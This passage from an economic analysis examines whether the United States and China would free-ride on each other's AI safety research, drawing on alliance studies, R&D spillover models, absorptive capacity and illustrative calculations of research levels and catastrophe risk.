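Under this demanding definition, a country that ignored both superpowers when setting its budget would score zero and count as a free-rider, so the test cannot separate free-riding from indifference. An ally that slowed its spending when American spending sped up would be better evidence of crowding out. Plümper and Neumayer's estimates show this clearly for only four of the twelve: the Netherlands, Belgium, France and Turkey.

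Studies with wider coverage also give little support to the idea that small allies free-ride most. PoliSciData's *Free-Riding in Alliances?* summarizes a 2021 study by the political scientist Joshua Alley of 204 alliances formed between 1919 and 2007, which found little evidence that states with a small share of their alliance's economy free-ride. Statecraft Lab (2021), where Alley was a research associate, suggests that security may be less of a public good than the theory assumes, or that allies bargain over who pays. Pedersen and Ohrt found no support for a link between size and free-riding in NATO between 2009 and 2019. They conclude that small allies still free-ride, but less than expected, because defense spending also brings them benefits of their own.

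Allies differ from rivals in ways that matter here. An ally is usually glad to see its partner stronger, and allies have treaties and can discuss each other's budgets. The evidence on NATO is therefore of little direct use in predicting how the United States and China would respond to each other's safety research.

Part of Olson and Zeckhauser's argument carries over to AI safety. They wrote that states facing a common danger have a reason to treat each other as allies, with or without a formal agreement. If an AI catastrophe would hurt both the United States and China, the two are allies in that one respect. They also concluded that suspicion among allies can make an alliance's forces larger, because each member arms partly against the others and all of them benefit from the extra strength. Similarly, a state that studies how to keep its AI under control because it fears losing a war may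 produce findings that protect its rival too.

*Brothers in Arms* (2010), an experiment on alliances in conflict, found that people free-rode on their allies much less than theory predicts, even when they could not communicate and would not meet again. But this solidarity could quickly fade or vanish once the outside enemy was gone. The United States and China have no common human enemy in AI, only a common risk of accidents, and nobody knows whether a shared risk would produce the same solidarity. The participants were also individuals spending modest sums, and governments may be less generous.

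### Evidence from agricultural research

Agricultural research is a closer comparison to AI safety research than tanks are, because it produces knowledge. American states fund it separately, and farmers in one state can often use what another state has paid to discover. The US Department of Agriculture (USDA) uses this to argue for adding federal money to state spending.

Khanna, Huffman and Sandler (1994), in *Agricultural Research Expenditures in the United States*, tested two models of state spending on agricultural research, using data from 48 states between 1951 and 1985. In the pure public-good model, any state's research is equally useful to all states, so a neighbor's spending can replace a state's own. In the joint-product model, research also brings a benefit that only the state doing it receives. For example, a wheat variety bred for Kansas soil helps Kansas most, even if breeders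 elsewhere learn from it. The joint-product model fit an overwhelming number of the states.

Governments that could learn from each other's research mostly behaved as if their own research gave them something extra. This is a serious problem for the extreme result in the illustration, where one state pays nothing. AI safety research may also give something extra to the country that does it, for instance by making its own models more useful or its own weapons more dependable. But the finding does not mean that the states spent enough, because a state can have a private reason to do some research and still ignore what that research is worth to its neighbors.

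American states are only loosely comparable to rival powers. Kansas does not fear that Nebraska will use better wheat against it, and Congress can add money when the states spend too little. The agricultural evidence is therefore a better guide to how governments treat other governments' findings than to how much enemies would share. Studies of companies' research spending give a better idea of what rivals do with each other's findings, because the companies are real competitors.

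### Whether high stakes are enough

State 1 in the illustration is a "privileged group" in Olson's sense, because it has so much at stake that it pays for safety research regardless of what its rival does. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, gives an idea of how large the stakes might be for the United States.

Jones starts from the value of about $10 million that American agencies place on a life. At that value, a person would pay $100,000, more than a year's income per head, to avoid a 1% risk of death. In the model, a society gives up some consumption to reduce a one-time risk of extinction from AI. The baseline assumes that the risk is 1%, that it is realized after ten years, and that spending can remove at most half of it. Spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of that removable part. On these assumptions, it is worth spending 15.8%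 of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk to 0.67%. This calculation counts only people alive today.

Several of these inputs are guesses, so Jones also ran ten million simulations with a wide range of values. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP and was at least 1% in 65.1% of the runs. In 33.1% of them it was zero, mostly because the risk was small or spending did little to reduce it. A government with those beliefs would spend nothing even without a rival to rely on.

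Jones's figures describe how much would be worth spending, which may be far from what governments actually spend. Jones concludes that we are very likely spending too little. The figures cover any spending that reduces the risk, not only research, and the model has a single decision-maker and no rival.

A second country is easy to add, because Jones's formula for the risk has the same exponential form as the illustration, apart from the part of the risk that no spending can remove. If another country's spending reduces the risk as much per dollar as American spending does, the stakes in Jones's baseline are high enough that the other country would have to spend about 21% of American GDP every year before it was best for the United States to spend nothing.

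A country will choose to spend less on AI safety when a rival also spends on it. If both countries were like the United States in Jones's baseline, each would choose to spend about 9.0% of its GDP, compared with 15.8% if it were alone. The best plan for the two together would be for each to spend 13.3%.

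## How the spillover rate changes research and risk

When a rival can use everything a state discovers, the two do less research in total than when nothing leaks. Real spillover rates lie between these extremes. Economists have studied this range mainly for companies that compete in one market and learn from each other's research. Most of them build on the model of a market with two sellers in *Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D in Duopoly with Spillovers* by d'Aspremont and Jacquemin (1988).

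### Two companies that learn from each other

The two companies sell the same product. Each first decides how much research to do and then, knowing the other's choice, how much to produce. Research lowers the cost of making each unit. Company 1 starts with a unit cost of A, which falls by x_1 through its own research and by βx_2 through the part of company 2's results that reaches it:

unit cost of company 1 = A − x_1 − βx_2

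The price is a − bQ, where Q is the companies' total output, so the price falls as they sell more. Company 1 spends γx_1²/2 on research to cut its unit cost by x_1, and a higher γ (gamma) makes research more expensive. Because this spending grows with the square of x_1, each further cut of the same size costs more than the last.

The solution starts from the production stage, because each company looks ahead to it when it plans its research. Once research is over, each company produces the amount that earns it the most, given what the other produces. For company 1 this is

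output of company 1 = [(a − A) + (2 − β)x_1 + (2β − 1)x_2] / 3b

Cutting a company's own unit cost raises its output twice as much as an equal cut in its rival's unit cost lowers it. If we count the smaller effect as 1, each unit of company 1's research changes its own output by 2 − β, because the research lowers its own cost but also helps company 2. Each unit of company 2's research changes company 1's output by 2β − 1, because company 1 learns from the research but faces a stronger competitor.

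Company 1's profit is b times the square of its output, minus the cost of its research. Each company chooses the research that maximizes its profit, taking the other's research as given. Since the companies are identical, they choose the same amount:

research per company, acting separately = (a − A)(2 − β) / [4.5bγ − (2 − β)(1 + β)]

d'Aspremont and Jacquemin compare this with two companies that choose their research together, to maximize their combined profit, but still compete on sales:

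research per company, chosen jointly = (a − A)(1 + β) / [4.5bγ − (1 + β)²]

The formulas differ only in that 1 + β replaces 2 − β, and these are equal when β is 0.5. Companies that coordinate do more research than companies that don't when β is above 0.5, and less when it is below. The table sets a − A = 1, b = 1 and γ = 2.

| β | Research per company, acting separately | Usable research, own plus spillover | Research per company, chosen jointly |
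|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.286 | 0.286 | 0.125 |
| 0.5 | 0.222 | 0.333 | 0.222 |
| 1 | 0.143 | 0.286 | 0.400 |

When companies act separately, each does half as much research at β = 1 as at β = 0, but has the same amount of usable research. Amir, Garcia and colleagues (2011) note in *R&D as a Prisoner's Dilemma and R&D-Avoiding Cartels* that a company's own research generally falls steadily in the model as β rises, while its usable research rises until β reaches 0.5 and then declines.

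### Why the companies do less research

Amir and colleagues describe the fall in research as free-riding on the rival's work, but the algebra suggests a somewhat different cause. If β is 1 in the example, company 1 would do 0.125 of research if company 2 did none, and does 0.143 when company 2 also does 0.143. Company 1 does more research when it can use its rival's results because its costs are lower, so it sells more, and any further cost reduction applies to more units.

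Outflow discourages research because the more of a company's findings leak, the more its spending strengthens its competitor. Following a 1992 paper by the economists Morton Kamien, Eitan Muller and Israel Zang, Hinloopen (1998), in *Strategic R&D Cooperatives*, separates this effect from the effect of one company's research on the profits of both, which a company acting alone ignores. When β is above 0.5, company 1's research helps company 2 on balance, so two companies that ignore this effect do less research than would maximize their joint profit. When β is below 0.5, company 1's research hurts company 2 on balance, and the companies do more than would maximize their joint profit.

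With β at 0, each company in the example earns 0.102 when both do 0.286 units of research, but would earn 0.111 if neither did any. A company that stopped alone, however, would lose sales to the other. Amir and colleagues call this a prisoner's dilemma, where each side's best choice leaves both worse off, and show that it cannot arise in this model when β is above 0.2. Customers gain from the research because they pay less.

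If there are more than two companies, low spillovers can lead them to do more research than is best for society. *Knowledge Spillover Network and Optimal R&D Policy in Oligopoly* (2026) finds that the best policy is then to tax research. Two companies always choose less research than is best for companies and customers together. When β is 0, for example, they choose 0.286, while the best amount is 0.333.

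When β is above 0.5, companies that cooperate on both research and sales come closest to the ideal amount of research, although they sell too little. When β is at most about 0.4, companies that compete on both come closest. D'Aspremont and Jacquemin (1988) mistakenly concluded that cooperating on both also came closest at low β, because they had reversed an inequality. They corrected it in a 1990 erratum.

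### What carries over to states

A state may also hesitate to do research that strengthens its rival, especially in a race. The difference between research done and research available for use also applies here.

Much else in the model does not apply to AI safety. The model has no accidents, so a company never suffers from its rival's mistakes. It also has no prize for finishing first, because a company with slightly higher costs sells slightly less. And companies always want lower costs, whereas a state gains little from further reducing the risk of an AI catastrophe once that risk is very small.

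The model is also doubtful when β is high. Amir (1998), in *Modelling Imperfectly Appropriable R&D via Spillovers*, argued that it is invalid for large spillovers, and the 2000 journal version calls it "of questionable validity" there. The problem is how the model adds up research results. If β is 1, two laboratories that spend the same amount each end up with twice the cost reduction they would achieve alone. One laboratory with both budgets would achieve only 1.41 times as much, the square root of 2, because research gets more expensive as it goes on. In the model, companies therefore do better to split a budget between two laboratories than to pool it whenever β is above 0.41. Amir and colleagues give the same limit. The table's result for β = 1 is best read as showing only the direction of the effect.

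### Adding accidents that cross borders

A model of two states must include accidents and harm that crosses borders. The following illustration uses invented numbers. It extends the earlier case of complete spillover to any value of β and gives each state its own AI system.

Let r_1 and r_2 be the amounts of safety research that the states do. State 1's protection is its own research plus the part of state 2's that reaches it:

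S_1 = r_1 + βr_2

The chance that state 1's system causes a catastrophe is e^(−S_1), so each unit of protection cuts the risk to 37% of what it was. An accident in state 1 costs state 1 an amount L. An accident in state 2 costs state 1 σL, where σ is the shared-harm fraction. Each unit of research costs c. State 1 wants to minimize

L[e^(−S_1) + σe^(−S_2)] + c·r_1

One more unit of research helps state 1 in two ways. It makes state 1's own system safer, which is worth Le^(−S_1). A fraction β of the new knowledge also reaches state 2 and makes its system safer, and state 1 feels a fraction σ of that improvement, worth σβLe^(−S_2). State 1 keeps adding research until the two gains together equal c. Since the states are identical, they end up with the same protection, and the risk for each system is

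risk when each state decides alone = c / [L(1 + σβ)]

Each state's protection S is ln(1/risk). Each state does S/(1 + β) units of research, because when both do one unit, each gets 1 + β units of protection.

If the states chose together, they would count every gain to both. A unit of research protects the state that does it and, at rate β, the other one, and each accident costs the pair L(1 + σ). The risk would then be

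risk when the states decide together = c / [L(1 + σ)(1 + β)]

The table sets L/c = 10, so an accident costs its own country ten times as much as a unit of research.

| σ | β | Research per state | Risk per system | Best research per state | Best risk per system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2.30 | 10% | 2.30 | 10% |
| 0 | 0.5 | 1.54 | 10% | 1.81 | 6.7% |
| 0 | 1 | 1.15 | 10% | 1.50 | 5% |
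| 0.5 | 0 | 2.30 | 10% | 2.71 | 6.7% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.68 | 8% | 2.08 | 4.4% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.35 | 6.7% | 1.70 | 3.3% |
| 1 | 0 | 2.30 | 10% | 3.00 | 5% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.81 | 6.7% | 2.27 | 3.3% |
| 1 | 1 | 1.50 | 5% | 1.84 | 2.5% |

When β is 1, the model determines only the states' total research, so either state could pay for more of it. The table assumes an even split. If one state had more at stake, it would pay for all of it, as in the earlier illustration.

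### Research can fall while safety rises

When σ is 0, full spillover halves each state's research and leaves the risk at 10%, because each state still wants 2.30 units of protection and cuts its own research by as much as it receives. Full spillover also halves research and leaves the risk unchanged under any other relationship between protection and risk, as long as each unit of research costs the same. If research gets more expensive as a state does more of it, perhaps because good researchers are scarce, spillover lowers the risk even when σ is 0, because a state that does less research pays less for its last unit and so wants more protection.

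When σ is 1, spillover cuts research by about a third, from 2.30 to 1.50 units, and halves the risk. The risk falls because each state also counts the accidents that its leaked findings prevent abroad. Without spillover, a state's research can't prevent accidents abroad, so each state does 2.30 units whatever the value of σ.

When σ is 1, raising β from 0 to 1 increases crowding out from nothing to 0.80 units per state but reduces underprovision from 0.69 to 0.35. A government auditor who saw research budgets fall by a third might mistakenly conclude that underprovision was getting worse. When σ is 0, the auditor would be right in one respect, because states choose the best amount of research when nothing leaks, and spillover makes them fall short of it.

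The risk also stays higher than under the best joint plan, except when σ and β are both 0. When σ is 1, it is twice the best level at every value of β. When σ is 0, it rises from the best level at β = 0 to twice that level at β = 1.

Still, the spillover helps the states much more than free-riding hurts them. When σ = 1, each state's research plus its expected accident losses, measured in units of research, totals 4.30 if no findings leak and 2.50 if all of them do. If the states also stopped free-riding, the total would fall only to 2.34. Two governments that kept all their findings secret to prevent free-riding would each lose about twelve times as much as they had lost to free-riding.

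That comparison assumes that findings flow both ways. Suppose instead that state 2 can use half of state 1's findings and state 1 can use none of state 2's, with σ still at 1. State 1 then does 3.00 units of research, more than it would if nothing leaked, because it hopes to make state 2's system safer. But state 2 cuts its own research to 0.80 units and keeps its risk at 10%. State 1's total cost is 4.50, compared with 4.30 if it leaked nothing, while state 2's falls to 2.30. An open country therefore has some reason to complain about a secretive one, even when it would suffer fully from the secretive country's accidents.

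In the symmetric illustration, spillover never makes either state less safe. In practice it could, if a state disliked helping its rival enough to cut its research sharply. The same reluctance is why usable research declines in d'Aspremont and Jacquemin's model once β passes 0.5. Risk compensation could also make a state less safe. The illustration leaves out both possibilities and assumes that a state can use a rival's findings without doing research of its own.

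### How countries respond to each other's research

In the illustration, a state responds to its rival's research by doing less of its own. The best evidence on how countries actually respond covers public research in general. *The Effects of U.S. Public R&D on Global Growth* (De Souza, Fieldhouse and colleagues, 2026) looks at changes in five US federal agencies' research budgets that were not a response to economic conditions. It follows productivity, the output a country gets from given amounts of labor and capital, in 69 other countries between 1980 and 2019.

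A budget increase equal to 1% of the accumulated stock of federal research raised foreign productivity by about 1% after 12 years. For nondefense research, the United States captured at most about half of the total gain. Defense research had a smaller and less lasting effect abroad. The researchers note that many defense innovations start out classified, and that defense money goes mainly to development and nondefense money to basic research. The difference fits the low spillover rates one would expect for military safety data.

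De Souza and colleagues also tested for free-riding directly by asking whether other countries cut their own research when the United States did more, and they found the opposite. Foreign companies and universities did modestly more research, and the number of researchers in other wealthy countries seems to have risen too, though the estimates are imprecise. *The Intellectual Spoils of War?* (Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen, 2019) likewise found that when one government pays for more research in an industry, companies in the same industry abroad spend more of their own money on research.

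These results count against the idea that governments and companies routinely cut their research because they can read someone else's. They are closer to d'Aspremont and Jacquemin's model with β above 0.5, in which a rival's research makes a company's own more worthwhile. But most of this research leads to new products and profits, and a country has no obvious limit on how much of those it wants. There is a limit to how much research a country wants if it only prevents rare disasters, so a rival's findings may replace more of it. The evidence therefore applies better to methods like RLHF, which also make products more useful, than to tests for dangerous capabilities.

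De Souza and colleagues could not measure how research responded in countries outside the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy democracies, although the non-OECD countries had the largest productivity gains. They also stress that they tested only whether other countries cut their research, and that countries can still benefit from American research they did not pay for.

### What a joint research programme adds

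Two states that want to do better can share their findings, coordinate their budgets, or do both. Katsoulacos and Ulph (1996), in *Endogenous Innovation Spillovers and Technology Policy*, argue that sharing must be separated from coordinating once companies can control how much they leak. Hinloopen uses Kamien, Muller and Zang's (1992) names for the possible arrangements. In an R&D cartel, companies set their research budgets together but do not exchange results. In a research joint venture, they exchange all results but set their own budgets. In a joint venture cartel, they set budgets together and exchange all results.

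The illustration gives the following results for two states whose findings would otherwise not leak at all.

| Arrangement | σ = 0: research per state | σ = 0: risk | σ = 1: research per state | σ = 1: risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cooperation | 2.30 | 10% | 2.30 | 10% |
| Coordinated budgets only | 2.30 | 10% | 3.00 | 5% |
| Shared results only | 1.15 | 10% | 1.50 | 5% |
| Both | 1.50 | 5% | 1.84 | 2.5% |

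If harm does not cross borders, coordinating budgets without sharing results achieves nothing, because neither state's research affects the other. If harm is fully shared, coordination alone and sharing alone each halve the risk, but sharing does so with half as much research as coordination. Only doing both achieves the best outcome. *Competing Research Joint Ventures* (Kamien and Zang, 1993) finds a similar result for companies. When all the companies in an industry share all their results and coordinate their spending, prices are lower and profits higher than with sharing alone, coordination alone or neither.

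Companies whose findings leak little cut safety research when they coordinate, from 0.286 to 0.125 units in the example with β = 0. But states in the illustration never do less safety research when they coordinate, because neither loses anything when the other becomes safer. Rival militaries might see each other's safety gains as a loss.

A joint programme removes the incentive to free-ride by changing what research costs each partner. Hinloopen explains that companies which agree in advance to split the cost know that no partner can free-ride on them. Suppose the two states jointly fund one laboratory, share all its findings, and each pay half the cost of every unit of research. When σ is 1 and the risk is 2.5%, another unit is worth exactly half its cost to each state, so both want the laboratory to stop there, which is the best point for the pair. This is Olson and Zeckhauser's remedy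 for military alliances, applied to two states with equal stakes.

A promise to spend money on safety research at home is weaker than a payment into a common fund, because the payment is much easier to check than the amount of research a rival does in its own laboratories. Amir and colleagues observe that an agreement on research levels does not enforce itself, and that partners may find it difficult or impossible to monitor each other. In the illustration, if each state has promised 1.84 units and all findings are shared, a state that secretly cut its research to 1.15 would save 0.69 and lose only 0.50 through the higher risk.

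*The gains from cooperative R&D with a concave technology and spillovers* (Lambertini and Rossini, 2004) also supports the case for a single laboratory, using a different model of how research lowers costs, in which costs approach zero but never reach it. At any spillover rate β below 1, two companies earn more and their customers are better off when the companies jointly fund one laboratory than when they run two separate ones, because they pay for the work only once. Hinloopen notes that cooperating companies may therefore spend less on research and still have as much of it to use.

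Joint programmes also change β. In their erratum, d'Aspremont and Jacquemin write that spillovers are higher among members of an agreement than outside it, and reach 1 when partners communicate perfectly, for example in integrated laboratories. They expect generic research to leak more than applied development in any case, so rivals may find it easier to agree to share it. In *Noncooperative versus cooperative R&D with endogenous spillover rates*, Amir, Evstigneev and Wooders (2001) find that companies that can choose both their research and how much of it to share with one another would essentially always share either as much or as little as possible. Two states in the illustration would choose to share everything.

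Hinloopen's main worry about cooperation among companies is that those that meet to discuss research will also fix prices. This has no close counterpart in AI safety, since nobody is obviously worse off if two governments cooperate to make AI safer. But research partners can also agree on standards that newcomers find hard to meet, and two leading AI powers could do the same to everyone else.

The larger obstacle to a shared laboratory between rivals is probably that it gives both sides everything it learns, including methods that make a model more capable as well as safer. That degree of openness removes the incentive to free-ride, but rivals usually avoid it.

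## When using a rival's findings takes research of one's own

In the illustration so far, a state can use its rival's findings without doing any research itself. The rival's work can therefore readily replace the state's own, which is the third premise of the free-riding argument. That premise is weaker if a state has to do its own research before it can understand what its rival publishes.

Two states' research efforts are strategic substitutes if more research by one lowers the other's incentive to do more, and strategic complements if it raises that incentive. One state's research can crowd out the other's only if their efforts are substitutes. If they are complements, a government that reads about a rival's breakthrough will want to fund more research.

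### Research as a way of learning

*Innovation and Learning* (Cohen and Levinthal, 1989) assumed that companies do research both to make discoveries and to learn from other people's, and called these the "two faces" of R&D. *Absorptive Capacity* (Cohen and Levinthal, 1990) defined its title phrase as a company's ability to recognize the value of outside information, take it in and put it to commercial use. This ability depends mostly on what the company's people already know. In one study they cite, students who knew the programming language Pascal learned LISP much more effectively than students for whom LISP was a first language.

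In their model, a company's technical knowledge comes from its own research, from competitors' findings that leak out, and from sources outside the industry such as universities. Its own research counts in full, but the rest counts only in proportion to the company's absorptive capacity, which rises with its own research. A company that closed its laboratory would make no more discoveries of its own and would also learn much less from its competitors.

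Leaks therefore both discourage and encourage research. They discourage it, as in d'Aspremont and Jacquemin's model, because a company's leaked findings strengthen its competitors. They encourage it because a company gains more from its competitors' leaked findings if it does research itself. The second effect is stronger when learning is hard, partly because the company then needs more research of its own to learn anything, and partly because its competitors struggle to use what it leaks. It is also stronger when a competitor's progress does the company little damage.

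Cohen and Levinthal tested these ideas on 1,719 business units of 318 American companies, using their R&D spending as a share of sales from 1975 to 1977. Because they had no direct measure of how hard learning was in each industry, they used a survey in which research managers rated, on a seven-point scale, how much each of eleven sciences mattered to progress in their industry. They assumed that basic sciences such as physics are harder for companies to learn from than applied sciences such as metallurgy, because their results are less targeted to companies' needs.

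Each additional point of relevance for a basic science was associated with R&D spending about 0.19% of sales higher, while each additional point for an applied science was associated with spending about 0.08% of sales lower. Leaks also discouraged research less in industries that relied on basic science. In chemicals and electrical equipment, two of the four broad industries with enough data to study separately, companies spent more on research where findings leaked more, though under one estimation method the result fell just short of statistical significance.

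These are comparisons between industries, and industries that draw on physics or chemistry may do more research simply because they have more to discover. The results fit the theory but don't rule out that explanation.

### Absorptive capacity in the illustration

The illustration can include learning if a state's use of its rival's findings depends on its own research. State 1's protection becomes

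S_1 = r_1 + b·r_1·r_2

Here b·r_1 is the fraction of state 2's research that state 1 can use, so the formula makes sense only while b·r_1 is no more than 1. If b is 0.5, state 1 can use a quarter of state 2's research when it does half a unit itself, and none when it does nothing. To keep the effect of learning separate, suppose that all the harm from an accident stays at home (σ = 0). State 1 then minimizes

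L·e^(−S_1) + c·r_1

One more unit of its own research now brings 1 + b·r_2 units of protection, because it also helps state 1 learn from state 2. State 1 adds research until the value of that protection equals the cost c, which gives

r_1 = ln[(L/c)(1 + b·r_2)] / (1 + b·r_2)

When state 2 does more research, state 1 needs less research of its own for each unit of protection. State 1 always ends up with more protection, but it may do more or less research itself, just as a household whose heating costs halve will probably keep its house warmer but may still spend less on heating. State 1 does more research if its protection is below 1 (a risk of catastrophe above 37%) and less if its protection is above 1.

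If two identical states learn nothing from each other's research (b = 0), each does ln(L/c) units of research. A small increase in b raises that amount only if the amount is below 1, which means L/c must be below e, about 2.72. The table gives results for low and high stakes.

| L/c | b | Research per state | Protection | Risk per system | Best research per state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 67% | 0.41 |
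| 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.63 | 53% | 0.69 |
| 10 | 0 | 2.30 | 2.30 | 10% | 2.30 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 1.60 | 2.89 | 5.5% | 1.76 |

A state does more research in response to its rival's research only if it cares little about the danger or finds research very expensive. For example, a state with L/c = 0.9 would do no research if its rival did none, but it would do 0.20 units if its rival did 1 unit and b were 0.5. For a state with high stakes, the two sides' research efforts are still substitutes, and the third premise holds in a weaker form.

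Free-riding is weaker here because no state can free-ride completely. A state that does no research learns nothing from its rival, so any state with L/c above 1 does some research whatever its rival does. When learning was effortless, a state with slightly less at stake than its rival did none. Spillover also makes both states safer here even though σ is 0, whereas with effortless learning the risk stayed at 10%.

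States still do too little research when they must do some of their own to use a rival's findings. When L/c is 1.5, spillover raises each state's research by 0.09 units, so crowding out is negative, but each state does 0.19 units less than would be best for the pair. When L/c is 10, the shortfall is 0.16 units, compared with 0.35 when states could use all findings without doing research of their own.

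The 37% threshold comes from assuming that each unit of protection cuts the risk by the same proportion, and a different relationship would change the threshold. But whenever extra protection is worth little to a state that is already well protected, making protection easier to obtain will at some point lead the state to do less research.

### Two objections from economic theory

For companies, too, absorptive capacity can reduce research. Grünfeld (2001), in *Meet Me Halfway but don't Rush*, pointed out that Cohen and Levinthal had not solved their model analytically with all the strategic responses included. Grünfeld added learning to d'Aspremont and Jacquemin's model of two competing companies by making the fraction of a competitor's research that a company can use equal to

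(γ + a·x) / (1 + a·x)

where x is the company's own research, γ is the fraction it would learn without doing any, and a measures how much its research helps it learn. If γ is 0 and a is 1, a company that does one unit of research can use half of its competitor's.

Grünfeld found that, compared with the version in which companies learn without effort, they do more research only if the market is small or the learning effect is weak. Otherwise they do less. Each company gains from learning, but its growing ability to learn discourages its competitor from doing research, which leaves less to learn from. The illustration behaves similarly, with high stakes corresponding to a large market. A stronger learning effect again makes an increase in research less likely. When b is 0.5, the L/c threshold below which research rises drops from 2.72 to about 2.3.

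The other objection is that a spillover is worth less when it is hard to absorb. *Absorptive capacity, R&D spillovers, and public policy* (Leahy and Neary, 2007) measures the difficulty of absorbing a competitor's research on a scale from 0 (effortless) to 1 (impossible). In one version of its model, two companies do equal amounts of research and can see all of each other's findings. If the difficulty is 0.5, a unit of the competitor's research is worth only a fifth as much to a company as a unit of its own. The company's own research is worth 25% more than it would be if absorption were effortless, because it also lets the company use some of the competitor's.

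A company's own research cannot help it learn from rivals if that learning is effortless or impossible. The incentive to do research in order to learn is strongest when learning is moderately difficult. Leahy and Neary conclude that the case for joint research is weaker when findings are hard to absorb, because each company's work helps the other less and they gain less by coordinating. If absorption is hard enough, customers and companies together are better off when the companies compete than when they coordinate their research and share everything.

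That last result depends partly on cooperating companies selling less at higher prices, which has no clear parallel in AI safety. But a treaty giving two states access to each other's safety papers might help them much less than one would expect from the number of papers. Cohen and Levinthal make the same point about companies, which must also fund their own research to benefit from a joint venture in a fast-moving field.

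Research from outside the rivalry also changes the incentives. Leahy and Neary show that when companies need their own research to absorb university findings, more university research makes leaks to competitors relatively less important, which weakens one reason for holding back on research. Safety research published by a third country might have this effect on the United States and China. In the illustration, though, outside findings would have exactly the same effect as more research by the rival. A state with high stakes would end up safer but do less research of its own.

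### The parallel with climate technology

Climate policy has the same free-riding problem, because every country benefits when another cuts its emissions. Aghion and Jaravel (2015), in *Knowledge Spillovers, Innovation and Growth*, apply absorptive capacity to it. They describe work by Daron Acemoglu and colleagues in which rich countries steer their own research toward clean technology and help it spread. Poorer countries, which mostly adopt technology invented elsewhere, then direct their own efforts toward clean technology because it has become more worthwhile. Rich countries may be able to prevent an environmental disaster this way even if poorer countries do not tax pollution.

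This reverses the usual prediction about free-riding. Research in one region encourages research in another, because the second region has to invest to use what the first has found. Aghion and Jaravel call it "an open empirical question" whether the effect is large enough. They also warn that free trade can undo it, because if one region taxes dirty production, the others gain an advantage in dirty goods and may specialize in them.

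A country with very little absorptive capacity may not respond to more outside knowledge at all, because the extra knowledge does not make it worthwhile to start catching up. The United States and China are in a better position, since both already develop advanced AI. But a country that learns to build cheap solar panels also gets electricity, so the parallel between solar panels and AI safety is closest for methods such as RLHF, which make AI more useful as well as safer.

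### How R&D responds to other people's R&D

Companies tend to do more research when others do more, but the response is small. It is hard to measure because a company may learn from another's research or be threatened by it as a competitor. Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen (2013), in *Identifying technology spillovers and product market rivalry*, separated the two effects in data on American companies. They treated two companies as close in technology if they patented in similar fields, and close in the market if they sold in similar industries. A company may therefore learn from another without competing with it, or the reverse.

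*Have R&D Spillovers Declined in the 21st Century?* (Lucking, Bloom and Van Reenen, 2019) extended the study from 705 companies to 1,985, with data up to 2015. A company's R&D spending relative to its sales rose by about 1.2% when companies close to it in technology did 10% more research, and by about 0.5% when companies close to it in the market did 10% more. In the original sample, the estimated response to companies close in technology was similar in size but too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

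A new opportunity, such as faster chips, could lead all the companies in a field to spend more at once, even if none of them responded to the others. To account for this, Lucking and colleagues used changes in state and federal tax credits, which made research cheaper for some companies than for others. With this method, the estimated response to companies close in technology rose to about 1.9%, while the response to market rivals stayed at about 0.5%.

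Companies can do too little research even when their efforts are complements. Lucking and colleagues estimate that an extra dollar of R&D returns 58% to society and 14% to the company that spends it. They conclude that companies substantially underinvest, even though each company's research encourages the others to do a little more.

For defense research, the evidence comes from Moretti and colleagues, who compared private R&D spending with earlier government funding, using data on industries in OECD countries and on individual French companies. Because governments may fund industries that are already doing well, the researchers relied on the changes in funding that defense spending would predict, which depend more on military needs. They found an increase in company research abroad, but this was a response by private companies, mostly in allied countries, so it is weaker evidence about how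 a rival's government would set its safety budget. Some of those companies may also have spent more to keep up with foreign competitors, without learning from them.

In *Voluntary R&D cooperation in experimental duopoly markets*, Suetens had laboratory participants play companies that chose how much research to do and then competed on sales. The experiment used two spillover rates and varied whether participants could communicate. When spillovers were complete and participants could communicate, their research moved toward the level that was best for them jointly. In every other case, it moved toward the level theory predicts for companies acting separately.

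In d'Aspremont and Jacquemin's model, that separate level is much lower than the joint one when spillovers are complete. The experiment therefore suggests that people do hold back research when findings pass to a competitor automatically, and that talking to each other can stop them from doing so. It does not test absorptive capacity, because the participants did not have to work to use each other's results. The company data cover cases in which learning takes work, but neither the data nor the experiment covers research whose main purpose is to prevent accidents.

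### What a state needs in order to use a safety method

The staff, computing power and model access a state needs to use a published safety method vary with the method, as the rough judgments below suggest.

| Kind of method | What a state needs to use it | Can a rival's work replace its own? |
|---|---|---|
| General evaluation software | Engineers and permission to query the model | Mostly |
| Training on human preferences (RLHF) | The model's weights, computing power for further training, people to rate answers, and engineers who have done similar training | Mostly, if the state already has companies that train large models |
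| Dangerous-capability evaluation | Specialists in fields such as biology, and testers who can draw out a model's best performance | Partly |
| Interpretability | The model's weights, computing power to record activity inside the network, and researchers who have studied similar networks | Much less |

According to Cohen and Levinthal, knowledge is harder to absorb when it is complex, builds heavily on earlier findings, comes from a fast-moving field, exists only as unwritten know-how, or has little to do with the reader's own problems. Most of these difficulties apply less to evaluation software, since the code is explicit and someone wrote it for others to run. They apply more to interpretability, because a researcher needs experience to tell a real feature of a network from a misleading pattern.

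Access to models may be the hardest requirement for a government to meet by itself. Companies hold the weights of most leading models, so a government agency that understands a new method may still be unable to apply it. The agency would need an agreement with the companies, the legal power to compel access, or a good open model to work on.

Cohen and Levinthal found a similar problem inside companies. Firms often rely on "gatekeepers", employees who follow outside research and explain it to their colleagues, but this works only if the colleagues know enough to use it. A national AI safety institute could be a gatekeeper for its country. Even if it read every safety paper a rival published, the country would absorb very little if the engineers who train its models could not apply the findings.

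Much of the knowledge needed to use a safety method is not specific to safety. The engineers who train a model to be useful can also train it to refuse dangerous requests, often with the same computers and similar code. According to Cohen and Levinthal, companies often gain absorptive capacity as a by-product of other work, including manufacturing. A state that races to build better AI may therefore be able to use its rival's safety findings while doing little safety research itself. This is a serious objection to the idea that states must do their own safety research to learn from a rival's. It is strongest for RLHF and weaker for interpretability, where building capable models gives less of the specialized experience needed to understand the research.

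A state may also fail to notice what it is missing. Cohen and Levinthal observe that a company needs some absorptive capacity to judge how much more would be worth having, so companies that neglect a field can go on neglecting it. Similarly, a government that does no safety research might not recognize an important finding when its rival publishes one. To outsiders, this would look like indifference or free-riding, but the government would get little protection from its rival's work.

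### Could AI systems make learning cheap?

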